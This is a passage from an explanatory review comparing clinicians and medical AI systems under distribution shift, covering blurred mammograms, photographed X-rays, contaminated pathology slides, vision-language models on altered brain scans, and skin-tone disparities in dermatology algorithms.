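The results are still probably fine. A second independent surprise of the same strength would raise the probability of distortion to 32%, and a third would raise it to 59%. If the doctor started from 30% because the laboratory had a history of bad batches, and the surprising result were nine times as likely with distortion as without it, that one result would raise the probability to 79%.

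Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, tested how well people make this kind of judgement. None of the participants took part as clinicians. In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago watched a computer draw balls from a bin that held mostly red ones. Before each draw, the computer might switch permanently to a bin that held mostly blue ones. Participants knew the contents of both bins and the chance of a switch, and after each ball they stated the probability that the switch had occurred.

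The researchers varied how different the bins were and how often switches happened. If one bin is 60% red and the other 60% blue, and the chance of a switch is 2%, a blue ball on the first draw should raise the probability of a switch only to 3%. If the bins are 90% red and 90% blue and the chance is 20%, the same blue ball should raise it to 69%.

Participants distinguished far too little between such situations. In the most stable condition with the least informative balls, a blue ball raised their estimates by 2 percentage points instead of about 6. In the least stable condition with the most informative balls, it raised them by 12 points instead of 23. Participants reacted too weakly in 11 of the 12 conditions, and the shortfall was greatest where the evidence was strongest.

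Massey and Wu call this *system neglect*, meaning that people respond mainly to the signal in front of them and give too little weight to the process that produced it. If so, people should lean more towards overreaction when changes are rare and signals are noisy, and more towards underreaction when changes are frequent and signals are clear. System neglect does not determine how strongly people react overall.

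A second experiment, with 32 undergraduates, tested whether random error could explain the pattern. When the correct answer is close to 100%, random errors can only push estimates down, which would look like underreaction. The researchers therefore chose sequences whose correct final answer was always near 40%, 50% or 60%. The pattern remained, and 29 of the 32 participants showed it in most comparisons.

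Outright overreaction was easier to see in the third experiment, in which 50 students only had to predict the next ball's colour. The best strategy is to start predicting blue once a switch is more likely than not. In the most stable, noisiest condition, students first predicted blue when the probability of a switch averaged only 11%. In the least stable, clearest condition, they waited until it averaged 90%. They also changed their predictions 42% more often than the best strategy would have.

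Practice made only a modest difference. *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025) gave each of 240 students 20 rounds under the same conditions and showed them after every round whether and when the switch had happened. Average performance did not improve, although students did get better in some conditions with clear signals. *Demand forecasting behavior* (Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen, 2011) found the pattern beyond coloured balls, in laboratory forecasts of demand, where misjudgements did more harm in stable environments than in unstable ones.

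If doctors reason in the same way, a doctor in a quiet practice would overreact to two strange cases in one week, and a doctor in a fast-moving outbreak with a reliable test would revise old assumptions too slowly. This extrapolates from students, whose task differed from that of doctors. Doctors have some advantages, since they can talk to colleagues and order a test that settles the matter. But nobody tells them the chance of a change, and they may never learn whether a diagnosis was right, whereas the students got complete feedback within minutes.

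### Missing what has become rare

A fall in prevalence can change how a person reads an image, although it does not by itself change how an algorithm scores it. People miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Volunteers with no medical role looked for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

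Radiologists show a similar pattern. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a separate session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Prevalence may not explain the whole difference, because a special reading session differs from a working day in other ways, including how closely people concentrate.

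The earlier *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (Gur, Rockette and colleagues, 2003) found no significant effect of prevalence on the AUC when 14 observers read chest images in sets where the share with an abnormality ranged from 2% to 28%. Both findings can be right, because a reader who ranks the images as well as before but now wants stronger evidence before calling anything cancer will miss more cancers with the same AUC. The highest share in Gur's study was also well below 50%.

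Under Bayes' rule, readers should, up to a point, require stronger evidence for rarer conditions, because a faint shadow is less likely to be cancer where cancer is uncommon. Readers seem to make this adjustment unprompted, while a frozen algorithm with a fixed cut-off needs someone to correct it. In screening, an adjustment that reduces false alarms can still be bad for patients, because a missed cancer is the more harmful error.

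The effect also complicates comparisons between radiologists and algorithms. Researchers often include many abnormal cases in a test set to save time. Radiologists may catch a larger share of them in such a test than they would in ordinary screening, and an algorithm gets no such benefit.

### Old habits

Doctors also had to change how they interpreted a positive troponin result when high-sensitivity tests made it a less specific sign of a heart attack. As evidence that clinicians had difficulty, Finlayson and colleagues cite an article by Vaz, Guimaraes and Dutra (2019) on interpreting the test in intensive care, where severe infection and kidney failure can also raise troponin. The example establishes that the adjustment was hard, but Finlayson and colleagues do not say how often doctors misread the new results or for how long.

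Doctors' experience, like an algorithm's training data, comes from the past. They can hear about a new test in a minute, but habits built on hundreds of patients may take much longer to fade.

Experience alone does not seem to keep doctors up to date. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005) reviewed 62 studies in *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care*. In 52% of the studies, doctors with more years in practice did worse on every measure, and in another 21% they did worse on some. Only one study found that they did better on all. Most of the measures concerned medical knowledge or adherence to standards of care, so the results are better evidence of how well doctors keep up with new practice than of how well they diagnose. Most of the studies also compared older doctors with younger ones instead of following the same doctors over time. The findings fit the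 idea that many doctors go on practising roughly as they learned to, but they cannot prove it.

*Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* (Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues, 2017) found that 10.8% of patients treated by hospital doctors under 40 died within 30 days, compared with 12.1% of those treated by doctors aged 60 or over, after adjustment for differences between patients. Among doctors who treated many patients, age made no difference. Treating many patients may help older doctors keep up to date, or those who still treat many may be the ones who would have kept up to date anyway.

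## Clinicians and algorithms tested on altered images

Researchers can create a covariate shift by altering a medical image without changing the disease in it. If they blur a mammogram that shows a cancer, the right answer is still cancer, so any loss of accuracy comes from the blur. A hospital that buys a new scanner can rarely isolate the scanner's effect this way, because its patients also change in the meantime. But an alteration made on a computer may rarely occur in clinics, and some of these experiments never tested clinicians on both the original and the altered images.

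### Blurred mammograms

In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) tested radiologists and neural networks on mammograms with and without blurring. Ten radiologists of varying experience read 720 mammography exams and judged whether each breast contained a cancer. Of the 1,440 breasts, 62 did. The researchers blurred the images with a filter that removes fine detail, at nine levels from none to severe.

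Each radiologist saw each exam only once, at a level chosen at random, because a second reading of the same exam would not have been independent of the first. The researchers also trained five copies of a breast-screening network from different random starting points. Each copy read every exam at all nine levels, since a network's earlier readings do not affect its later ones. The researchers repeated the work with a second network design and reached the same conclusions.

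On average, only about one radiologist read any given exam at any given level. Raw percentages could therefore mislead, since one level might by chance have received harder exams or more cautious radiologists. Makino and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a statistical model in which four terms add up to the log odds (the logarithm of the odds) that a reader calls a breast cancerous:

log odds of calling cancer = lesion type + exam + blur + reader

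The lesion-type term covers how readily readers diagnose cancer for that type of lesion in general, and the exam term covers how suspicious the particular exam looks. The reader term accounts for some people and networks diagnosing cancer more readily than others. After accounting for these differences, the model estimates the effect of blur separately for each level and type of lesion. The fitted model also fills in the missing readings by predicting how each radiologist would have judged the exams at the other eight levels.

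The researchers measured two outcomes. *Predictive confidence* is how strongly a reader leans towards calling cancer, rightly or wrongly. *Class separability*, which is closer to accuracy, is how far the predictions for breasts with cancer differ from those for breasts without it. It ranges from 0, if the two sets of predictions have the same distribution, to 1, if they do not overlap.

Microcalcifications are tiny calcium deposits that look like white specks on a mammogram, and blur easily hides them. Blur made both radiologists and networks worse at reading them. The radiologists' separability fell steadily over the milder levels of blur and then levelled off, while the networks' stayed constant at first and fell at the severe levels. Soft tissue lesions, such as masses, spread over a larger area. Blur had almost no effect on how radiologists read them, but it reduced the networks' confidence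 and separability.

When Makino and colleagues pooled the two types of lesion, this difference disappeared, and radiologists and networks seemed to cope with blur about equally well. Invented figures show how that can happen:

| Cancers found | Sharp images | Blurred images |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, microcalcifications | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Radiologists, soft tissue lesions | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
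| Radiologists, total | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Networks, microcalcifications | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Networks, soft tissue lesions | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Networks, total | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

The totals are identical, even though blur halves these radiologists' detections of one type of lesion and does not reduce their detections of the other. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a pattern within groups vanishes or reverses in the combined data. Most comparisons of clinicians with algorithms report only a total, so they may hide such differences.

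### Lost information or unfamiliar images

A network can do worse on blurred images because the blur destroyed information or because the network was not trained on blurred images. To separate the two explanations, Makino and colleagues trained new networks on images with the same blur as the test images. On soft tissue lesions, these networks separated cancers from other cases about as well as networks trained and tested on sharp images. The blurred images still held enough information, so the original networks had failed mainly because the test images differed from their training images. On microcalcifications, training on blurred images helped only slightly, so much of the drop in performance came from missing detail.

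Networks trained on blurred images withstood blur better than the radiologists on microcalcifications and about as well on soft tissue lesions. The radiologists had no comparable practice, and the researchers considered it impractical to give them any. The result that favours radiologists therefore applies to networks without this training. Developers who expect blurred images can remove much of the disadvantage by training on them, but they cannot do the same for a change that nobody expects.

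In an earlier study by the same group, *Understanding the robustness of deep neural network classifiers for breast cancer screening*, Oleszkiewicz, Makino and colleagues (2020) tested the two network designs without radiologists. Blur lowered the AUC from 0.91 to 0.87 for one design and from 0.83 to 0.77 for the other. They argued that some loss of accuracy is desirable, because blur obscures microcalcifications, an important early sign of cancer. A network completely unaffected by blur would probably be making little use of them.

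To find out where in the images the networks were getting the fine detail they used, Makino and colleagues asked seven radiologists to mark up to three suspicious regions per image in 120 of the exams. For soft tissue lesions, blurring only the area outside those regions reduced the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image. Much of the detail therefore lay outside the regions the radiologists had marked.

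In a preprint with the same title, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020) suggested that networks rely on the borders of soft tissue lesions, while radiologists make more use of the bright interior, which remains visible after blurring. Dense breast tissue often obscures the borders, so a network trained mostly on less dense breasts might lose accuracy in a population with denser ones. The experiment did not test this realistic shift. The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with the finding about marked regions, unless the radiologists' marks were too small to include the borders.

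The radiologists' steady performance on soft tissue lesions is based on few readings, so a modest decline could have gone unnoticed. The exams included only 30 such cancers. The ten radiologists' readings of these cancers were spread across nine levels, which gives about 33 per level, compared with 150 for the five networks.

Makino and colleagues chose an artificial filter to blur the images because they knew exactly what it removed. This exact kind of blur does not occur in clinics, but mammograms do blur when the patient or the machine moves, and the researchers expected their results to apply to that blur too.

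### Phone photographs of X-rays

Doctors sometimes photograph an X-ray with a phone and send it to a specialist for a second opinion. *CheXternal* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) tested eight chest X-ray models on such photographs. Different teams had trained the models on images from Stanford's hospital for a public competition. A physician photographed 668 X-rays on a computer screen, spending five seconds on each. The angle varied slightly between photographs, and some had glare or ripple patterns from the screen.

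The researchers scored models and radiologists on five findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, using the *Matthews correlation coefficient*. It combines all four kinds of right and wrong answers into one number, which is 1 for perfect performance and about 0 for guessing. The researchers also ran the models, without retraining them, on 420 X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center.

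| Average over five findings | Stanford X-rays | Photographs of them | NIH X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models | 0.570 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| Radiologists | 0.568 | not tested | 0.537 |

All eight models did significantly worse on photographs of the X-rays, but only three scored significantly below the radiologists. The radiologists read only the original X-rays, so this comparison is weak evidence of who copes better with photographs. If photographs also made radiologists less accurate, fewer than three models might have scored significantly below them. If radiologists were just as accurate with photographs, their advantage in robustness would be the full 0.036 that the models lost on average.

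Much of the models' shortfall was in detecting fluid around the lungs, where seven of the eight scored significantly below the radiologists. The models already trailed by an average of 0.050 on the original X-rays, and the gap widened to 0.099 on photographs. But photographs made no measurable difference to how well the models detected fluid in the lung tissue itself.

On the NIH X-rays, none of the models did significantly worse than the radiologists, and five did significantly better. Both sides have a score from Stanford here, so it is possible to calculate the algorithms' extra loss:

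extra loss = (0.570 − 0.578) − (0.568 − 0.537) = −0.039

The negative result means the radiologists' scores fell more than the models' did. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a different group of radiologists read the NIH images and may have been less accurate in general. The measure also depends on how common each finding is, and the researchers chose the NIH images to include at least 50 cases of each.

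The changes varied by finding here too. For an enlarged heart, the models' performance fell by 0.126 and the radiologists' by 0.074. Because both did worse, Rajpurkar and colleagues suggested that this finding might be harder to identify in the NIH images. That could explain the shared part of the decline, but not necessarily the models' larger drop. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, both groups improved, the models more than the radiologists.

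These results contrast with those of Zech and colleagues, whose pneumonia classifier lost much of its accuracy at an unfamiliar hospital when it could use the hospital an image came from as a shortcut. Rajpurkar and colleagues thought larger and better training datasets might explain the difference, but did not test this.

### Skin photographs from the internet

In *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier*, Han, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues (2022) tested Model Dermatology, a publicly available algorithm that covers 184 skin conditions, on 1,282 images from a melanoma forum on Reddit. Patients had taken the photographs themselves, so the poor quality was real. Five specialists decided the correct diagnoses by vote, mostly without a biopsy.

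The algorithm's first-choice diagnosis was right for 43.2% of the 787 photographs of adequate quality and 32.9% of the 495 inadequate ones. Six physicians who read the same photographs did not get worse, scoring 35.8% on the adequate ones and 38.4% on the inadequate ones. The algorithm was more accurate than the physicians on adequate photographs but less accurate on inadequate ones, a relative loss of 12.9 percentage points.

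The physicians were not experts in skin disease. Two had held a medical licence for less than a year, two were first-year residents (one in dermatology and one in plastic surgery), and two were general physicians with one and three years of experience. The study also included 32 laypeople, who could search the internet for about ten minutes per question and were right 19.2% of the time overall. Experienced dermatologists might react differently to poor photographs. They may recognise conditions from fine detail that beginners would not use, so their accuracy could fall more when that detail is missing.

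The study also used a component of the algorithm itself to decide which photographs were adequate, and that component may have marked down images that are hard for a network but clear to a person. If so, the physicians' accuracy held steady partly because their task had not become harder. The researchers also left out 24 cases that the specialists could not diagnose, mostly because of blur, and the physicians might have failed on these too. Unlike the mammography experiment, this one did not compare good and bad versions of the same image, so the mix of conditions may have differed between the two groups of photographs.

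Poor photo quality also made the algorithm miss more suspected cancers. At the more sensitive of its two fixed cut-offs, it flagged about 63 of 85 suspected cancers on the adequate photographs but only 20 of 38 on the inadequate ones. Its AUC fell only slightly, from 0.810 to 0.784, a difference that could be due to chance. The algorithm raised fewer false alarms on the inadequate photographs, whereas surgical ink caused false alarms in the melanoma classifier.

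### Stray tissue and dirt on pathology slides

Pathologists diagnose disease by examining thin slices of tissue on glass slides, which sometimes pick up fragments of another patient's tissue. *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models* (Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues, 2023) cites research that found such contamination on up to 3% of slides. According to Northwestern University's *When lab trained AI meets the real world mistakes can happen* (2024), pathologists who read 80 to 100 slides a day can expect two or three of them to be contaminated, and are trained to ignore the stray tissue.

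Irmakci and colleagues built three models for the placenta and one for prostate cancer. Each model divides a digital slide into small squares, gives every square a weight called *attention*, and bases its diagnosis on the weighted average of the squares. The researchers added squares from other organs as contaminants and left the patient's tissue untouched, so all the original evidence was still available. But because the weights add up to 1, any attention given to a contaminant is taken away from the patient's tissue.

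Every model became less accurate with at least one contaminant. The balanced accuracy of one placenta model for detecting damaged blood vessels fell from 0.74 to 0.69 when the researchers added one square of prostate for every 100 of placenta. At ten squares per 100, its accuracy was close to chance. The prostate model wrongly reported cancer in 20 of 314 cancer-free samples at first, and in about 51 after the researchers added ten squares of bladder per 100 of prostate.

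In the most extreme test, ten squares of bladder tissue, totalling 0.033 square millimetres, led the model to report prostate cancer in 97% of the cancer-free samples. This is a worst case, because the researchers chose the ten squares that had received the most attention. The bladder tissue came from a low-grade tumour, so the model was reacting to abnormal tissue. Its diagnosis was still wrong, and a pathologist should recognise that the fragment comes from another organ.

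No pathologist read the contaminated slides, however. As evidence of how pathologists perform, Irmakci and colleagues cite American training standards, which treat spotting stray tissue as an early skill, and a review of 276 legal claims over misdiagnosis, only one of which involved a stray fragment. Legal claims are a poor measure of error, since many mistakes never lead to one. In the research on contamination, 0.4% of the contaminants were also judged to carry a high risk of misdiagnosis, so pathologists are unlikely to be immune to such errors.

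Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues (2021), in *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology*, came a little closer to comparing a model with humans. They tested a prostate cancer model, which had been more than 98% accurate on slides from other hospitals, with twelve alterations, including dust, threads, greasy fingerprints and poor focus. At two levels of blur that pathologists still found tolerable, the model missed 0.7% and 5.0% of the image squares that contained cancer. Guidelines leave pathologists to decide whether a slide is sharp enough, so they could approve an image on which the model makes additional errors.

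These figures overstate the net damage because the researchers included only squares that the model had classified correctly before the alteration. Its score therefore started at a perfect 1.0 and could only fall. An alteration that changed some answers at random would count as a loss, even if it corrected just as many errors among the excluded squares. Even rotating the squares, which does not change the tissue, lowered the F1 score by up to 0.024. The pathologists judged whether blurred images were tolerable, but the study did not measure how accurately they diagnosed them at any level of blur.

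*Automated Classification of Lymphoma Subtypes From Histopathological Images* (2026) compared a deep-learning model with experienced pathologists. The model classified lymphomas more accurately and reportedly had a particular advantage on images with blurred edges. But the researchers did not blur the images themselves and had no sharp versions for comparison, so the pathologists may have found those cases harder for other reasons.

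Newer models still have this problem. *Foundation artificial intelligence models enable high-accuracy diagnostic differentiation of hybrid neurofibroma/schwannoma* (2026) describes models that distinguish nerve sheath tumours. The training slides had pen marks and jagged scanning edges, while the test slides had blur and local scanning defects. According to the study, this mismatch is a key reason the models lost accuracy.

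### Reordered and incomplete brain scans

Vision-language models are language models that also accept images. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on brain MRI scans from 90 patients. Half had glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, and half had a tumour that had spread to the brain from elsewhere. The two can look very similar. The models received the whole scan, which is a stack of image slices, with an instruction to name one of the two diagnoses or answer "unsure".

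The researchers then changed only the presentation. In one test, they reversed the order of the slices. In another, they swapped only the order in which the prompt listed the two diagnoses. Neither change affects the medical evidence, so a reliable reader should give the same answer. In a third test, they removed every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it. The table gives the results for scans taken with a contrast agent.

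| Model | Correct on the original scan | Changed answer with slices reversed | Changed answer with diagnoses swapped | Named a diagnosis without the tumour slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 11.1% | 6.7% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.2% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.0% | 7.8% | 14.4% | 31.1% |
| MedGemma-27B | 63.6% | 23.9% | 59.1% | 76.1% |

MedGemma, the only one of the four that its developer had specially adapted to medicine, was the least stable. On scans taken without the contrast agent, it changed its answer in 48.9% of cases when the order of the slices was reversed and in 67.8% when the order of the diagnoses was reversed. Some changes corrected an earlier mistake or replaced a diagnosis with "unsure", but many made its answers worse. After the diagnoses were reversed, MedGemma no longer gave the correct diagnosis for 55.8% of the scans without contrast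 that it had originally diagnosed correctly.

No radiologist read the reordered scans, so there is no human rate to compare with the models' rates. Radiologists might also change some answers if they read such difficult scans twice. The reordering tests show a weakness that a hospital would want to know about before using these models, but they do not establish that radiologists lack it.

To check the test with missing slices against a human, the researchers had a neuroradiologist read 30 of the incomplete scans without knowing the diagnoses. The neuroradiologist answered "unsure" and judged the remaining images insufficient for all 30. The models could also answer "unsure" but often named a diagnosis. Unlike the other tests, this one removes the evidence, so it measures whether a reader notices the problem and correctly withholds a diagnosis.

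One neuroradiologist and 30 scans are a small sample. A reader who wrongly named a diagnosis in one case out of ten would have about a 4% chance of answering "unsure" all 30 times. The study did not ask the neuroradiologist to diagnose complete scans, so it is unclear how often they would have been unsure with the tumour in view. A model can look cautious just by abstaining often. On the second type of scan, Qwen answered "unsure" for 98.9% of the incomplete stacks, but also for 28.9% of the complete ones.

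A hospital is unlikely to send a scan with every tumour slice missing, though an incomplete upload is possible. The models' overconfidence also depended partly on the prompt. When the researchers explicitly told GPT-5.4 to choose "unsure" if the evidence was insufficient, it named a diagnosis for 20.0% of incomplete contrast scans, down from 26.7%, while its answers on complete scans hardly changed.

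## Clinicians and algorithms tested on new patients and diseases

Moving to a new clinic can change the patients, the cameras, the range of diseases and how advanced each disease is, all at once. Tests on new patients are therefore closer to real hospital conditions than tests on altered images, but their results are harder to interpret.

### Approved systems in familiar and unfamiliar places

*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) provides the broadest comparison. Chen, Li and Lin looked for studies of AI systems that regulators had approved or hospitals were already using. From 296,499 articles, they kept 171 studies with 209,772 patients. They called an evaluation in-distribution if it took place in the country or city where the system was developed, and out-of-distribution if it took place in another city or country.

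The table shows average accuracy, the share of all judgements that were correct. P is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if AI and clinicians were equally accurate.

| Setting | AI | Clinicians | AI's lead | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 82.9% | 77.3% | 5.6 points | below .001 |
| Out-of-distribution | 74.1% | 76.3% | −2.2 points | .45 |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 76.7% | 82.2% | −5.5 points | .48 |

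If the first two rows are treated as "before" and "after", the algorithms' extra loss is

extra loss = (82.9 − 74.1) − (77.3 − 76.3) = 7.8 percentage points

Average accuracy in the studies in new places was almost nine points lower for the algorithms and one point lower for the clinicians. Within each study, AI and clinicians judged the same cases, so they can be compared fairly with each other. The rows can't be compared in the same way because they cover different studies of different systems. Deep-learning systems in the review averaged 83.9% and simpler methods 78.9%, so if the studies in new places used more of the simpler methods, the AI average would be lower there even if no system had lost accuracy by moving.

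Geography is also a crude measure of change. A hospital still counts as familiar after it buys a new scanner, but one in the next city may count as unfamiliar even if its scanners are identical. A test in another city of the same country seems to fit both of the review's definitions. Performance also doesn't necessarily drop in a new place. The chest X-ray models in *CheXternal* scored about as well on another institution's images as on Stanford's.

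Calculated back from the P value of .45, the plausible range in unfamiliar settings runs from AI being about 8 points behind clinicians to 3 or 4 points ahead. Chen and colleagues describe AI as losing its superiority in these settings but staying level with clinicians, which the data do not establish. In lower-middle-income countries, AI trailed by 5.5 points, almost as much as it led by in familiar settings. That deficit is not statistically significant, largely because the review had only about eight groups of patients from such countries. It had none from low-income countries.

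The evidence that the lead changed is stronger. The review does not report a direct test of the 7.8-point difference, but a rough calculation from its P values suggests that a difference this large would rarely arise by chance alone. The clinicians' overall average was 77.8%, higher than their average in either setting. This is impossible if the two settings include every comparison, so some studies must have been left out or counted differently.

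Chen and colleagues ended their search in January 2024 and warn that their results may not apply to language models. They also caution that clinicians in poorer countries may have worse equipment and heavier workloads, which would make their performance easier to match. Their figures do not fit that explanation well, since clinicians averaged 82.2% in lower-middle-income countries and 77.5% in richer ones. However, the first figure comes from very few studies.

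### Skin lesions from unfamiliar clinics

Dermatology researchers have made closer comparisons by scoring the same algorithms and people on familiar and unfamiliar images. In 2019, Philipp Tschandl of the Medical University of Vienna and colleagues compared 511 physicians with 139 algorithms from 77 laboratories. The developers had received more than 10,000 training images. According to The ASCO Post's *Performance of Machine-Learning Classifiers in the Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, the 27 physicians with more than ten years' experience averaged 18.78 correct diagnoses out of 30, and the top three algorithms averaged 25.43.

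The experts trailed these algorithms by 11.4% on images from sources that had supplied training data, but by only 3.6% on images from other sources. (These percentages must use a different measure from the scores out of 30, which differ by 22 percentage points.) The gap narrowed at least partly because the algorithms did worse. Medical Xpress' *Artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of skin lesions is superior to humans* (2019) reports that they were significantly less accurate on lesions from centres that had provided no training images.

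The experts probably still did worse than the algorithms on the unfamiliar images, because the 95% confidence interval for their deficit runs from 0.8% to 6.3%. However, two features of the design favoured the algorithms. The top three of the 139 algorithms probably ranked so high partly by luck on this set of images. The physicians also saw only the lesion, and Tschandl pointed out that they would normally examine the whole patient and consider age, risk and how long the problem had lasted.

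*Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) describes a later contest, the 2019 challenge of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, whose organisers wanted a more realistic test. In the contest, 64 teams trained algorithms on 25,331 images from Vienna and Barcelona. This is the contest in which the best algorithm's balanced accuracy fell from 82.0% to 58.8%.

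The higher score is for images from Vienna, an established benchmark, and the lower one is for images from Barcelona, which the organisers had assembled to reflect everyday practice. Both hospitals had supplied training images, so the fall does not measure the effect of moving to an unfamiliar hospital. Some of the Barcelona images showed diagnoses absent from the training data, but these explain less than half of the decline. Across all the algorithms, median balanced accuracy was 68% on the Vienna images, 49% on the Barcelona images without the new diagnoses, and 42% with them.

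The Vienna images also seem to have contained a shortcut. On images from one source in that collection, the top 25 algorithms correctly identified 99% of the moles but none of the melanomas. Combalia and colleagues think this probably happened because the mix of moles and melanomas was uneven across sources.

### Diagnoses missing from the training data

The 2019 contest also tested whether algorithms could recognise that a lesion was none of the eight diagnoses they had learned. The test images included scars, eczema, psoriasis and infections, which the algorithms could assign to a ninth category. Eighteen dermatologists diagnosed a sample of the same images under the same rules. The table shows how often each group was right for some of the diagnoses.

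| Diagnosis | Dermatologists | All algorithms | Top three algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 62% | 58% | 70% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 70% | 80% | 91% |
| Mole | 56% | 76% | 76% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 65% | 31% | 62% |
| Diagnosis absent from training | 26% | 6% | 1% |

The best algorithm still did better overall, with 18.95 correct answers out of 30 compared with the dermatologists' 15.7, even though about five images in each batch showed a diagnosis missing from its list. A hospital that looked only at the total would choose the algorithm and might not learn that it almost never recognised those cases.

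The top 25 algorithms classified 47% of the images whose diagnoses were missing from the training data as cancer, usually basal cell carcinoma, probably because that cancer is pink, like scars and inflamed skin. Most of these patients had something benign and, in a clinic, might have had a needless biopsy. One team had prepared for the problem by collecting extra pictures of warts, cysts and healthy skin. That team won the contest, but the top algorithm still recognised only 1.6% of the missing diagnoses, which are the "near" cases that out-of-distribution detection handles badly.

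The scoring may have discouraged caution. Balanced accuracy gives each of the nine answers equal weight, so an algorithm that never chose the ninth could lose at most a ninth of the score, while one that chose it too often would lose points on the other eight. That could explain why the top three algorithms did worse than the average entry on the missing diagnoses.

The dermatologists had known these diseases, such as eczema and psoriasis, since medical school. Their advantage therefore shows that their training was broader, but it is little evidence of how they would handle a disease no one had seen before. Even with that advantage, they were right only about a quarter of the time. They had practised on images from the training set, which contained only the eight listed diagnoses, and this may have made them less inclined to choose the ninth answer.

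### Darker skin and uncommon diseases

*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) tested three algorithms on 656 photographs of lesions biopsied at Stanford's clinics. One algorithm was a version of Model Dermatology, which Han and colleagues tested on internet photographs. The set included 208 images of light skin and 207 of dark skin, matched on diagnosis, age, sex and date. Three dermatologists also judged each photograph as benign or malignant, and the majority view counted as their answer.

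| | ModelDerm | DeepDerm | HAM 10000 | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC in earlier tests | 0.93–0.94 | 0.88 | 0.92 | none given |
| AUC, all 656 images | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| AUC, common diseases only | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Cancers detected, light skin | 41% | 69% | very few | 72% |
| Cancers detected, dark skin | 12% | 23% | very few | 59% |

Part of the steep decline in the first two rows reflects harder cases. Doctors rarely biopsy a lesion that is obviously harmless, so the Stanford set contained many ambiguous ones. The dermatologists' AUC of 0.72 suggests that they found the photographs difficult too, but any decline in their performance can't be measured without an earlier score.

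Comparisons within the Stanford set are more informative. Uncommon diseases reduced the dermatologists' AUC at least as much as the algorithms'. The dermatologists' AUC fell by 0.10, from 0.82 to 0.72, and the algorithms' fell by 0.09, 0.08 and 0.04.

In dark skin, by contrast, the dermatologists detected 13 percentage points fewer cancers than in light skin, while ModelDerm detected 29 points fewer and DeepDerm 46 points fewer. The algorithms' declines were therefore 16 and 33 points larger than the dermatologists'. The groups contained only 49 and 48 cancers, so the dermatologists' 13-point decline is less certain than the paper's tiny P value suggests. Their decline was steeper among common diseases, where they detected 93% of cancers in light skin and 62% in dark skin. ModelDerm's AUC showed no such drop for these diseases, possibly because its developers had trained it on both white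 and Asian patients.

The HAM 10000 algorithm had the highest AUC of the three on the Stanford images, meaning it was the best at ranking malignant lesions above benign ones. But it classified most lesions as benign because its cut-off for malignancy came from its original data and was far too high for the new photographs.

Daneshjou and colleagues then fine-tuned the two algorithms whose parameters they could access by continuing their training on some of the new images. DeepDerm's AUC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and HAM 10000's rose to 0.74 and 0.77. The gap between skin tones disappeared, and both algorithms did better than the dermatologists on dark skin, although the dermatologists, like the radiologists in the blurring experiment, received no comparable practice. Without the new images, training methods designed to make an algorithm perform more evenly across skin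 tones had not narrowed DeepDerm's gap. This is good evidence that a few hundred suitable examples can repair an algorithm.

Later work suggests that AI systems are still less accurate on darker skin. A meta-analysis, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, found that the AUC was 0.07 lower on average for darker skin. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* reports that in a 2025 test on 324 biopsy-confirmed images, ChatGPT-4o was significantly less accurate on melanoma in darker skin.

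### A changed mix of diseases

Rikhye and colleagues found no association between skin tone and errors by either the algorithm or the dermatologists, but only 63 patients had a recorded skin type in the darkest two of six categories, too few to rule out a difference. The changed mix of diseases did lower the algorithm's accuracy. Stanford's patients had more skin infections and fewer inflammatory conditions, such as acne, than the patients in the training data.

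The mix also affected whether the dermatologists or the algorithm did better on cases photographed by clinicians. The dermatologists had higher top-three accuracy on the original cases, by 78.7% to 73.6%, but the algorithm led by 83.6% to 77.3% when the cases were resampled to match the training mix. The algorithm, the doctors and the individual photographs were the same in both comparisons. On photographs taken by patients, the dermatologists did better with either mix.

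Adjusting the algorithm's scores to Stanford's mix of diseases, without retraining it, raised its accuracy on clinicians' photographs from 72.6% to 76.8% in the cases set aside for this test. The dermatologists scored 77.8% on the same cases.

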